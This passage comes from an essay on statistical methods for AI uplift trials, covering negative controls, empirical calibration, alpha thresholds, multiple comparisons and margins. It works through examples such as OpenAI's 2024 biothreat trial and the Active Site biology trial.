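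Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by running into errors and fixing them. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which fits this explanation, but they did not plan that comparison in advance.

Someone who used this quiz as a negative control would have concluded that the trial was biased against the AI group by 15 percentage points. They might then have adjusted another result upwards by the same amount, mistaking a real effect of AI for bias.

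The consultants took a similar test, answering five technical questions without ChatGPT after their tasks. The estimated effects of earlier access to ChatGPT ranged from −7.5 to +4.9 percentage points and averaged almost exactly zero. None was significant at the 0.05 level. The standard errors ranged from 2.7 to 5.2 points, so a modest gain or loss on any one question is still possible.

The earlier version of the paper concluded that workers retained little or no knowledge once they lost ChatGPT. The newer version reports only that it found no evidence of better answers. This is more accurate because the trial compared the groups' answers only after the tasks, and the control group had practised on the same kinds of task with training in Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. The two groups may have learned equally well, or neither may have learned anything.

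A result near zero doesn't justify treating the quiz as a negative control that the trial has passed. If AI had reduced learning and weaker participants had dropped out of the AI group, the two effects could have cancelled out.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows why an earlier score is useful alongside a quiz. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the study's statistical model separates initial ability from the change that followed.

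Researchers can add quiz questions about something the main task never touched, as a negative control. In Shen and Tamkin's study, where developers did tasks with the Trio library, these questions could have covered another Python library. Using AI for the Trio tasks should not have changed what the developers knew about that other library, but tiredness, low effort or secret use of AI during the quiz could still have affected their answers. In two of the pilot studies, 35% and 25% of participants used AI against the rules, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

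### The empirical null

A single negative control gives a rough estimate of bias. With many, researchers can see how bias varies and build a null distribution from it. The statistician Bradley Efron developed this idea for genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once and expect most to show no effect. They can therefore use the bulk of the results to estimate how far a null result typically strays from zero, which may be further than theory predicts. Efron called the distribution estimated this way the empirical null.

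Martijn Schuemie and colleagues adapted the idea to studies of drug safety, and called their method empirical calibration. Bots and colleagues report that the original work used sets of 37 and 67 negative controls. The method assumes that the biases follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the bias in the main result comes from the same curve. If the main estimate has standard error s, the calibrated test uses

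z = (estimate − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²).

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* derives this from the fact that the estimate contains only bias and chance error when the true effect is zero, so their variances add.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial finds an uplift of 8 points with a standard error of 3. The ordinary calculation gives z = 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.004. The trial's negative controls, however, centre on 2 points with a spread of 3. The calibrated calculation is

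z = (8 − 2) ÷ √(3² + 3²) = 6 ÷ 4.24 = 1.41,

which gives a p-value of about 0.08. Subtracting the average bias of 2 points would raise the p-value only to 0.023. The rest of the increase comes from not knowing how much bias this particular task has.

The spread of 3 is the standard deviation of the biases alone. The control estimates vary more because each also contains chance error. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 and each had a standard error of 4, the spread of the biases would be √(5² − 4²) = 3. An analyst who mistakenly used 5 instead of 3 would get a p-value of about 0.15.

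Calibration can change a study's conclusions. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 outcomes that stress should not affect. Ten of them were significant at a threshold of 0.00625, where chance alone would produce less than one. After calibration, none of the 22 was significant, and neither was any of the eight skin diseases it studied. Calibration changed little in *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, where between 91% and 96% of the negative controls' 95% intervals included "no effect", close to the expected 95%.

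Calibrated tests miss more real effects than uncalibrated ones. In the invented trial, the estimate would have to reach about 9 points, instead of 4.9, to be significant at the one-sided 0.05 level. Recruiting more people reduces only the chance error, so even an enormous trial would need an estimate of 6.9 points. Hiding the group labels from graders might therefore be a better use of money than doubling the number of participants.

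### Objections to calibrating an uplift trial

Researchers can rarely be certain that AI has no effect on a task, as the consultants' results show. Some comparisons, however, have a true effect of zero by design. Researchers can compare the groups' scores from before the trial, compare two groups given the same tool, or shuffle the group labels at random. These comparisons don't require a judgement about what the AI can do, but each can detect only some of the possible biases. A task where the true effect might not be zero can still be informative if researchers state beforehand the largest real effect they consider plausible. For example, if AI access could have improved the handwritten summaries by at most 1 point, at least 4 points of a 5-point difference would need another explanation.

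A more serious objection is that bias may differ between tasks. Graders have more room to be generous with an essay than with a short answer. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that a control can be biased even when the main result is not, and that two opposing biases can cancel out and make a control look unbiased. Researchers also cannot verify that the control and the main result have the same bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the two should share the same bias.

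Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by giving the controls the same graders, format and length as the main task, and by stating in advance which bias each control is meant to detect. Calibration also allows for some variation in bias between controls, which σ measures. But if every control is easier to grade fairly than the main task, the calibrated p-value will still be too small.

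Third, a few controls give a poor estimate of the spread. With five controls and an estimated spread of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 1.8 to 8.6, even if we ignore chance error in each control. The calibrated p-value could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.26. With 50 controls, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 to 3.7, and the p-value would be between 0.06 and 0.10. Controls within one trial also share the same participants. If the AI group happens to contain more capable people, it will do better on many of the controls, and this chance difference will look like a consistent bias.

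An organisation that runs many trials with the same procedures and graders could pool their negative controls, which would help with both difficulties. Researchers running a single trial with only a few controls should probably use them as a warning of bias, but not to calibrate the main p-value. They can still work out how much bias their result could withstand. In the invented trial, with an average bias of 2 points, the uplift stays significant at the one-sided 0.05 level only if the spread is below about 2 points. Readers can then judge whether the grading and other procedures were consistent enough to keep the spread that low.

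## How strong the evidence must be

Most researchers set alpha, the cut-off for declaring an effect, at 0.05 out of habit. For AI trials, serious arguments favor a cut-off ten times stricter, and others favor one several times looser.

### What alpha controls

Alpha limits only the risk of declaring an effect when there is none. It does not limit the risk of missing a real effect, which also depends on the size of the effect and of the trial. It also does not determine what share of declared effects are false, because that depends on how often the effects researchers test for are real.

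Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials with 80% power, and the AI has a real effect in 100 of them (invented numbers).

| | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Share of declared effects that are false | 36% | 5% |

If π is the proportion of tested effects that are real, the share in the last row is

(1 − π) × alpha ÷ [(1 − π) × alpha + π × power].

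Colquhoun (2014) used this kind of arithmetic in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* to argue that people who treat p = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The result relies heavily on assuming that only one tested effect in ten is real. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* points out that if 55% are real, the share of findings that are false at an alpha of 0.05 falls to about 5%. Power matters too, as *The N-Pact Factor* stresses. With one real effect in ten and only 20% power, 69% of declared effects would be false.

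Data from medicine suggest a lower figure than 36%. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* cites an analysis of 5,322 p-values from journal abstracts, which estimated that 14% of significant results were false, though critics have found problems with its method. Nobody has a comparable estimate for uplift trials. A one-in-ten prior chance of a real effect seems too pessimistic for the question of whether a capable assistant helps with office work, but it may be about right for a surprising claim about one subgroup.

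A result that only just passes the threshold is weaker evidence than these averages suggest, because the averages include results with much smaller p-values. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, estimates that under reasonable assumptions, there would be no real effect in at least 26% of experiments with a p-value of 0.047.

### The case for 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims that AI caused an effect, because early studies set precedents for a young field in which researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data. It also recommends that researchers report exact p-values and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "non-significant". Looser thresholds may apply to direct replications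 and to pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. By this standard, Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers with AI scored lower on a quiz (p = 0.010) would be "suggestive".

The 0.005 cut-off comes from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and more than 70 colleagues. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) identify two arguments for it in *Justify your alpha*. The first is that a stricter cut-off would reduce the share of false findings, and the second is that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence. The strength of the evidence can be measured with a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are if there is an effect to how probable they are if there is none. A p-value of 0.05 typically corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3, and Benjamin and colleagues put the figure for 0.005 at between 14 and 26.

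Results with p-values below 0.005 have also replicated more often. In a large replication project in psychology, about half (23 of 47) of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 reached p ≤ 0.05 again, compared with about a quarter (11 of 45) of those between 0.005 and 0.05. But Lakens and colleagues note that some researchers may have reanalysed their data until the p-value fell just below 0.05, which would produce the same pattern.

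Some critics accept a lower threshold but not this reason for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that thresholds should suit the context rather than match a Bayesian measure. *A Gentle Introduction to the Comparison Between Null Hypothesis Testing and Bayesian* cites Amrhein and Greenland, who think that a "suggestive" category may improve on a simple pass or fail, but that it does nothing to stop researchers from publishing only their favourable results.

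The exception for very large trials is also questionable. A real effect tends to produce very small p-values in a large trial, so a p-value just under 0.05 may be more likely if there is no effect. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, suggest lowering alpha as the sample grows. They calculate that a p-value must be below 0.046 to favour an effect at all with 100 people per group, and below about 0.014 with 1,000 per group. A large sample alone does not justify a looser standard than 0.005, though pre-registration may.

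### What a stricter threshold costs

The table above uses 80% power for both thresholds, which requires a larger trial at 0.005. If the trials were not enlarged, power at 0.005 would fall to about 50%. They would miss 50 of the 100 real effects instead of 20, and about 8% of the significant results would be false positives.

The required sample size is proportional to

(z for alpha + z for power)²,

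where each z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that probability on a bell curve. At 90% power, a one-sided test at 0.05 gives (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.6, and a two-sided test at 0.005 gives (2.807 + 1.282)² = 16.7, so the sample roughly doubles. To detect a rise in success from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 620 people per group instead of 320.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the expected effect is unknown. At an alpha of 0.005 and 80% power, that requires about 170 to 300 people per group. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed studies with a median of 110 participants in total, most of which would be too small. Lakens and colleagues worry that larger original studies would leave less money for replications and push researchers towards people who are easy to recruit, such as students.

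### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

When a company tests whether a model makes a dangerous task easier, a false alarm might delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, while missing a real effect could put a dangerous tool in the hands of millions of people. Using an alpha of 0.05 with 80% power means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, which makes sense only if false alarms are worse.

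Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their alpha before collecting data, ideally by comparing the costs and benefits. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* proposes choosing the alpha that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by their costs. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* also includes the probability that the effect is real:

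expected cost = (1 − π) × alpha × cost of a false alarm + π × beta × cost of a miss,

where beta is the probability of missing a real effect. Lowering alpha reduces the first term but raises beta, and so the second.

Lakens and Maier work through a trial with 64 people per group and a possible effect of half a standard deviation. If the effect is as likely to be real as not, and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the best alpha is 0.10. In 2,000 such studies, an alpha of 0.10 would produce 222 errors, compared with 250 at 0.05. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best alpha is 0.033. If the two errors are equally bad but the effect is four times as likely to be real as not, the best alpha is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the effect is as likely to be real as not and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, because the formula multiplies severity by probability.

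The table applies the rule to an invented trial of a dangerous task, with 100 people per group and a one-sided test. The example assumes a one in ten chance that the AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, and otherwise no effect. Losses are measured in multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

| Alpha | Chance of missing a real effect | Cost per 1,000 trials if both errors cost the same | Cost per 1,000 trials if a miss costs ten times as much |
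|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 82% | 87 | 829 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 95 | 545 |
| 0.22 | 19% | 217 | 390 |

If missing a real effect is as bad as a false positive, the best alpha is about 0.015. If it is ten times as bad, the best alpha is about 0.22, even though the effect is unlikely to be real.

Someone has to estimate the harm from each kind of error and the probability, and *Justify Your Alpha*, the primer that accompanies Lakens and Maier's software, acknowledges that both are hard to specify. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to understate the harm from a miss, so an outside body should at least review the figures. A threshold as loose as 0.22 would also raise many false alarms. A developer that ran five independent trials of harmless models would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold is therefore most useful when the first response is easy to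 carry out and reverse, such as running a larger trial while temporary safeguards are in place.

Researchers can hold scientific claims to a strict threshold while developers use a looser one for precautions. Researchers could describe a p-value of 0.03 as suggestive evidence of uplift, and a developer could still add safeguards because of it. Developers can also act without any statistically significant result. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how much protection is enough.

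### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test checks for an effect in only one direction. When the result is in that direction, the p-value is usually half the two-sided one, so a one-sided alpha of 0.05 is as lenient as a two-sided alpha of 0.10. Reports should therefore state whether a threshold is one-sided or two-sided.

One-sided tests suit trials of dangerous tasks, because a model that makes people worse at the task calls for the same response as one that has no effect. They are a poor choice for an employer, who would want to know if an AI assistant slowed staff down. If METR's first trial had tested only whether AI made developers faster, METR could not have called the 19% slowdown it found statistically significant.

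Researchers who use a one-sided test have to choose its direction before they see the results. If they wait to see which group did better and then test in that direction at the 0.05 level, their true false-positive rate is 10%.

### Several outcomes

An uplift trial can measure accuracy, speed and confidence on several tasks and for several kinds of participant. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. Testing every outcome in every subgroup at the 0.05 level takes 48 tests, and on average 2.4 of them will be significant even if the AI has no effect.

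The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. For 48 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 48, or about 0.001. The probability of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%, no matter how the outcomes are related. But the correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes rise and fall together, because ten measures of nearly the same thing don't provide ten separate chances of a false alarm.

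A permutation test can take those relationships into account:

1. For each outcome, calculate the difference between the groups divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels, keeping all of each person's results together.
3. Recalculate the statistic for every outcome, and record only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
5. For each outcome, find the proportion of shuffles (counting the actual assignment as one) whose largest statistic was at least as big as the one the trial found. This is its adjusted p-value.

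Keeping each person's results together preserves the correlations between outcomes. In a large trial with five outcomes, each pair correlated at 0.8, this method is about as strict as a one-sided test of each outcome at 0.019, whereas Bonferroni requires 0.010. Under the sharp null, the probability of any false alarm is at most alpha in a trial of any size. This also holds for the unaffected outcomes if the AI changes some of the others.

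Choosing one primary outcome in advance avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this, with the remaining outcomes as secondary evidence. If success has several parts, researchers can combine them into a single score, as long as they fix the weights beforehand.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows how much these choices can matter. The trial tested 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse risky questions. Everyone did five tasks, and OpenAI recorded accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty.

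Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every measure, task and cohort, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It added in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

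The report gives neither the number of tests nor the corrected threshold. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 combinations. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, the threshold was 0.001. With 25 people per group, a test at that threshold has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for an uncorrected test. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects.

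Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the correction for multiple comparisons became the main objection to the study. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the trial had one obvious question, whether access to an LLM makes people more accurate, and that a single planned question needs no correction. According to *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies*, correcting for multiple comparisons implies that false alarms are worse than misses. OpenAI wrote that misses could be much worse in this setting, so its correction worked against its own priorities.

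Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural primary outcome. But the uncorrected result in the footnote is convincing only if OpenAI chose that test before seeing the data. Otherwise, total accuracy is one of several summaries that might have turned out significant. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by naming total accuracy as the primary outcome in advance, with an alpha of 0.025 for each cohort if it wanted separate conclusions about experts and students.

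OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as grounds for greater concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was statistically significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 to make those cut-offs useful. OpenAI said more research was needed on how large an increase would be dangerous, which is a separate question from how strong the evidence is.

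### Looking at the data early

Researchers often want to check the results before a trial ends, especially if the trial is expensive. Suppose they run a two-sided test at the 0.05 level each time another fifth of the participants finishes, and stop as soon as a result is significant. If the AI has no effect, they will still find a significant effect about 14% of the time.

Researchers can allow for repeated looks at the data by spreading alpha over the planned looks. With one look halfway through and one at the end, testing at about 0.029 both times keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another common approach uses about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end, so the trial stops early only for a striking result and loses little power if it continues. A permutation test can handle repeated looks the same way it handles several outcomes, by recording the largest statistic across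 all the looks in each shuffle.

Checking enrolment, dropout or technical faults doesn't use up alpha, provided nobody compares the groups' success to decide whether to stop. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends monitoring such figures in real time, with numerical limits set in advance for pausing or ending data collection.

### Ten people in a laboratory

Some researchers think formal tests are the wrong tool for this kind of study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The pilot randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five. One group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Each person had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure.

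| | AI group | Control group | One-sided p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The study reports no tests, so the p-values do not come from it. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use the AI and where they go wrong.

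Random assignment makes a permutation test valid however much participants differ, so those differences are not a good reason to reject testing, although large ones reduce the test's power. Measurement is a bigger problem here. An expert helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the completion rates partly reflect that help.

The objection is much stronger when limited to very small trials. With five people per group, the only results favouring AI that reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05 are 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0 (successes with AI versus without). If AI raised the true success rate from 20% to 80%, the trial would have only a 38% chance of producing one of them. At an alpha of 0.005, only 5–0 would qualify, with an 11% chance. The first-attempt results fit anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 73. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their results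 as consistent with uplift, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift.

A small pilot can still reveal things that a statistical test would not. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. A few such cases show that this failure happens, without a p-value. Measuring how often it happens, or whether AI helps on balance, requires a larger trial.

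Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group. If a determined person has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after a failure, the trial would start with about 100 people, to observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people.

### The probability that the AI had an effect

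Decision-makers often want to know how likely it is that the AI helped, which a p-value cannot tell them. Bayesian analysis can, but it needs a starting probability:

odds of an effect after the trial = odds before the trial × Bayes factor.

If one tested effect in ten is real, the prior odds of a real effect are 1 to 9. A Bayes factor of 3 raises the probability of an effect from 10% to 25%, and a Bayes factor of 20 raises it to 69%. Under this assumption, a result that barely reaches p = 0.005 is far from conclusive.

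The answer depends on the exact question as well as the starting point. Suppose that before the Los Alamos pilot, we had considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely in each group. After the first attempts, the probability that the AI group's true rate was higher would be 88%, but this calculation assigns zero probability to the rates being exactly equal. If we instead start with a 90% probability that they are equal, and otherwise treat all rates as equally likely, the Bayes factor in favor of an effect is only 1.3, and the probability of any effect rises from 10% to about 12%.

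Neither starting point is obviously right, so researchers should report the results for several, including one that a sceptic would accept. The Bayesian approach lets a later trial start from the probabilities that an earlier one produced. But it does not protect against misleading stopping rules. Researchers who check repeatedly and stop once the probability of a benefit passes 95% will raise more false alarms than those who check once.

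### What to fix in advance

Before anyone compares the groups' results, researchers should record:

- the primary outcome and how they will score it
- the null hypothesis and whether the test is one-sided
- alpha, with the reasons for it
- the test statistic and any correction for several outcomes
- the sample size, or the schedule of looks and the threshold for each
- the rules for excluding participants and handling dropout.

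A public registry with dated entries makes this record easy to check. *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* describes how researchers can otherwise keep analysing until something is significant, then report it as though they had planned that test from the start.

Alpha has to be on the list because an error rate describes a procedure, not a single result. A trial that tests at 0.05 however the data turn out will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If researchers get a p-value of 0.08 and then choose a threshold of 0.10, their real false-positive rate depends on what they would have done with data they never saw, so nobody can tell what it is. It is at least 20% if they would have accepted 0.20 after a p-value of 0.15, and 100% if they would always have set the threshold just above their p-value. They can still report the p-value and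 let readers apply their own thresholds.

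## How large the effect must be, and what a null result rules out

A trial with 50,000 people in each group could detect an uplift of one percentage point with a p-value below 0.002, and an employer could still decide that one point isn't worth paying for. An assistant that doubles people's success rate could easily go undetected in a trial with ten people. Researchers therefore need a margin, the smallest uplift that would change the decision, and they should choose it before they see the data.

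### Where a margin comes from

Suppose an AI assistant costs an employer £300 per person per year, and each extra percentage point of success is worth £60 per person (invented figures). The employer breaks even at an uplift of 5 points, so 5 points is the margin. If the price halved, the margin would fall to 2.5 points, even though the assistant was no better.

For a dangerous task, a developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt it, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much harm each success would do. These estimates are very uncertain, so sensible experts could choose quite different margins. A rough margin fixed in advance is still much better than one chosen afterwards, because someone who has seen an uplift of 8 points can argue that only 10 or more would have mattered.

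### Testing against the margin

Write Δ for the true uplift and M for the margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-sided test | Δ ≤ 0 | The AI helps |
| Minimum-effect test | Δ ≤ M | The AI helps by more than the margin |
| Rule-out test | Δ ≥ M | Any benefit is smaller than the margin |
| Equivalence test | Δ ≤ −M or Δ ≥ M | Any benefit or harm is smaller than the margin |

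In a large trial, the minimum-effect and rule-out tests use the same statistic:

z = (estimated uplift − M) ÷ standard error.

At a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a z above 1.645 shows that the uplift exceeds the margin, and a z below −1.645 shows that it is below the margin. An equivalence test consists of two rule-out tests, one in each direction. Researchers can run both at the full alpha because they claim equivalence only if both succeed.

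A rule-out test gives developers a reason to run better trials. With an ordinary test, a developer who runs a small, careless trial will probably find no significant uplift, and may present that as reassurance. The same trial would probably fail a rule-out test, because its results would not exclude a large uplift.

When the outcome is a score, researchers can use a permutation test to test a margin as they would any other assumed effect. When the outcome is pass or fail, they can't subtract 10 percentage points from one person's result, so they normally use a confidence interval.

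### Reading the verdict from an interval

A 90% confidence interval matches these one-sided tests, because each end has a 5% risk of error. The table uses invented intervals and a margin of 10 points.

| 90% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 12 to 24 | The AI helps by more than the margin |
| 2 to 18 | The AI helps, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 1 to 8 | The AI helps, but by less than the margin |
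| −5 to 6 | No effect shown, and any effect is smaller than the margin |
| −6 to 16 | Inconclusive |

Researchers might report "no significant uplift" for either of the last two rows. A decision-maker who sees only that phrase can't tell whether the trial ruled out a 10-point uplift or was too small to detect one.

The same estimate can lead to different conclusions depending on the sample size. Suppose 44% of the AI group and 40% of the control group succeed. With 200 people per group, the interval runs from about −4 to 12 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, so the uplift is real but below the margin.

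Ruling out an effect can take a large trial. If the AI has no effect and 20% of people succeed in both groups, researchers need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a 10-point uplift, and about 800 per group to exclude a 5-point uplift. Showing equivalence, meaning a difference of less than 10 points in either direction, takes about 270 per group. If the AI really adds 5 points, excluding a 10-point uplift takes about 860 per group, because the true effect is closer to 10 points.

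Minimum-effect tests need many participants for the same reason. If the AI raises success from 20% to 40%, about 60 people per group are enough to show that it helps, but about 250 per group are needed to show that it adds more than 10 percentage points.

### When a difference and a ratio disagree

Researchers can state a margin as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice can reverse the verdict.

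| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

Both rows pass a margin of 8 points, but only the first passes a margin of 2 times.

The difference is the natural choice for counting extra successes. If 1,000 people attempt the task, AI adds 100 successes in either row. But a ratio usually carries over better to people outside the trial, who may have to find their own laboratory and materials and so succeed far less often.

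Ratios also multiply across the steps of a project. If a project has three independent steps and AI raises the success rate on each from 50% to 60%, overall success rises from 12.5% to about 22%, a factor of 1.7. If AI raises the rate on each step from 5% to 15%, overall success rises by a factor of 27, but only from 0.0125% to 0.34%.

Large ratios can make weak performance sound impressive. The trial by Zhang and colleagues reported a headline uplift of 4.16 times for novices answering biology questions, but *Novice Uplift?*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, objects that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%. This objection is fair if the worry is that novices become competent, but weaker if the worry is how many people succeed at least once, because tripling a small number of successes can still matter when the harm is great.

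The safest approach is to state a margin as a pair of success rates, such as "from 5% to 15%", and to decide beforehand which measure will count if the control group does much better or worse than expected, as happened in the largest laboratory trial so far.

### The Active Site trial and its plan

Hong and colleagues describe an eight-week biology trial run by Active Site, a US research non-profit. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

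Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. Using pilot simulations, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an uplift of 21.6 percentage points. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided z-test at the 0.05 level would have 90% power to detect that uplift. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast 12% and 27%.

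Besides switching from the z-test to Fisher's exact test, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial to match what their own staff could achieve. They made both changes before unblinding, so they could not have deliberately favoured one group.

Contamination was probably minor. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

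### What the trial could have detected

Given five successes among the 76 controls, the AI group needed 13 successes out of 77 for a statistically significant difference. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.041 for 13 successes and 0.064 for 12. The earlier figure of eight applies if the total number of successes stays at nine. The table repeats the calculation for other control group results.

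| Control group successes | AI group successes needed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 76 | 5 of 77 (6.5%) | 6.5 points | Undefined |
| 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 13 of 77 (16.9%) | 10.3 points | 2.6 |
| 15 of 76 (19.7%) | 26 of 77 (33.8%) | 14.0 points | 1.7 |
| 38 of 76 (50%) | 50 of 77 (64.9%) | 14.9 points | 1.3 |

When few people succeed, a trial can detect a smaller difference in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' success rates has to be larger. Active Site planned for roughly the control success rate in the third row of the table, but the actual rate was closer to the second row. If about 20% of controls had succeeded, as planned, the AI group would have had to succeed 1.7 times as often for the trial to detect an effect. Because only 6.6% did, it had to succeed 2.6 times as often.

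Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% with AI) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). They had planned for AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15 (40.4 ÷ 18.8), which would have raised it to about 14%. The trial had at best an even chance of detecting that increase. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 280 people per group with Fisher's exact test.

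### What its null result excludes

Newcombe's method, which is suited to small counts, gives a 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points for the difference in success rates. The result therefore excludes both the 21.6-point uplift the researchers planned for and the 15-point uplift in the forecasts. It does not exclude the corresponding ratios of success rates, because the planned ratio of 2.15 and the forecast ratio of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12) are both below 2.62, the upper limit of the interval for the ratio.

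The forecasters were clearly wrong about how often novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI would multiply that rate. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A lower estimate makes sense for anyone who had expected many novices to complete the sequence, but makes less sense for someone who already thought success was rare and worried that AI might double it.

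Even the claim of equivalence depends on the measure. The 90% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −8 to 5 percentage points, so they were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. We learn very little from this, because the control group's success rate was only 6.6%, and an AI that prevented every success would have lowered it by only 6.6 points.

#### Evidence from the other tasks

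Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each task.

| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. If the AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, it would do better on at least four about 19% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at most. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the last four tasks. These steps are far from independent, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be.

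To use all five tasks at once, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that allowed people to differ in skill and tasks to differ in difficulty. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (It is a coincidence that 2.62 is also the upper limit for the trial's main outcome.)

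The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. But it is less convincing than a planned test, because the researchers chose the model after seeing how few people had succeeded, and five tasks are a small sample for describing a typical task. The estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it is also consistent with a modest harm.

#### People and models the result does not cover

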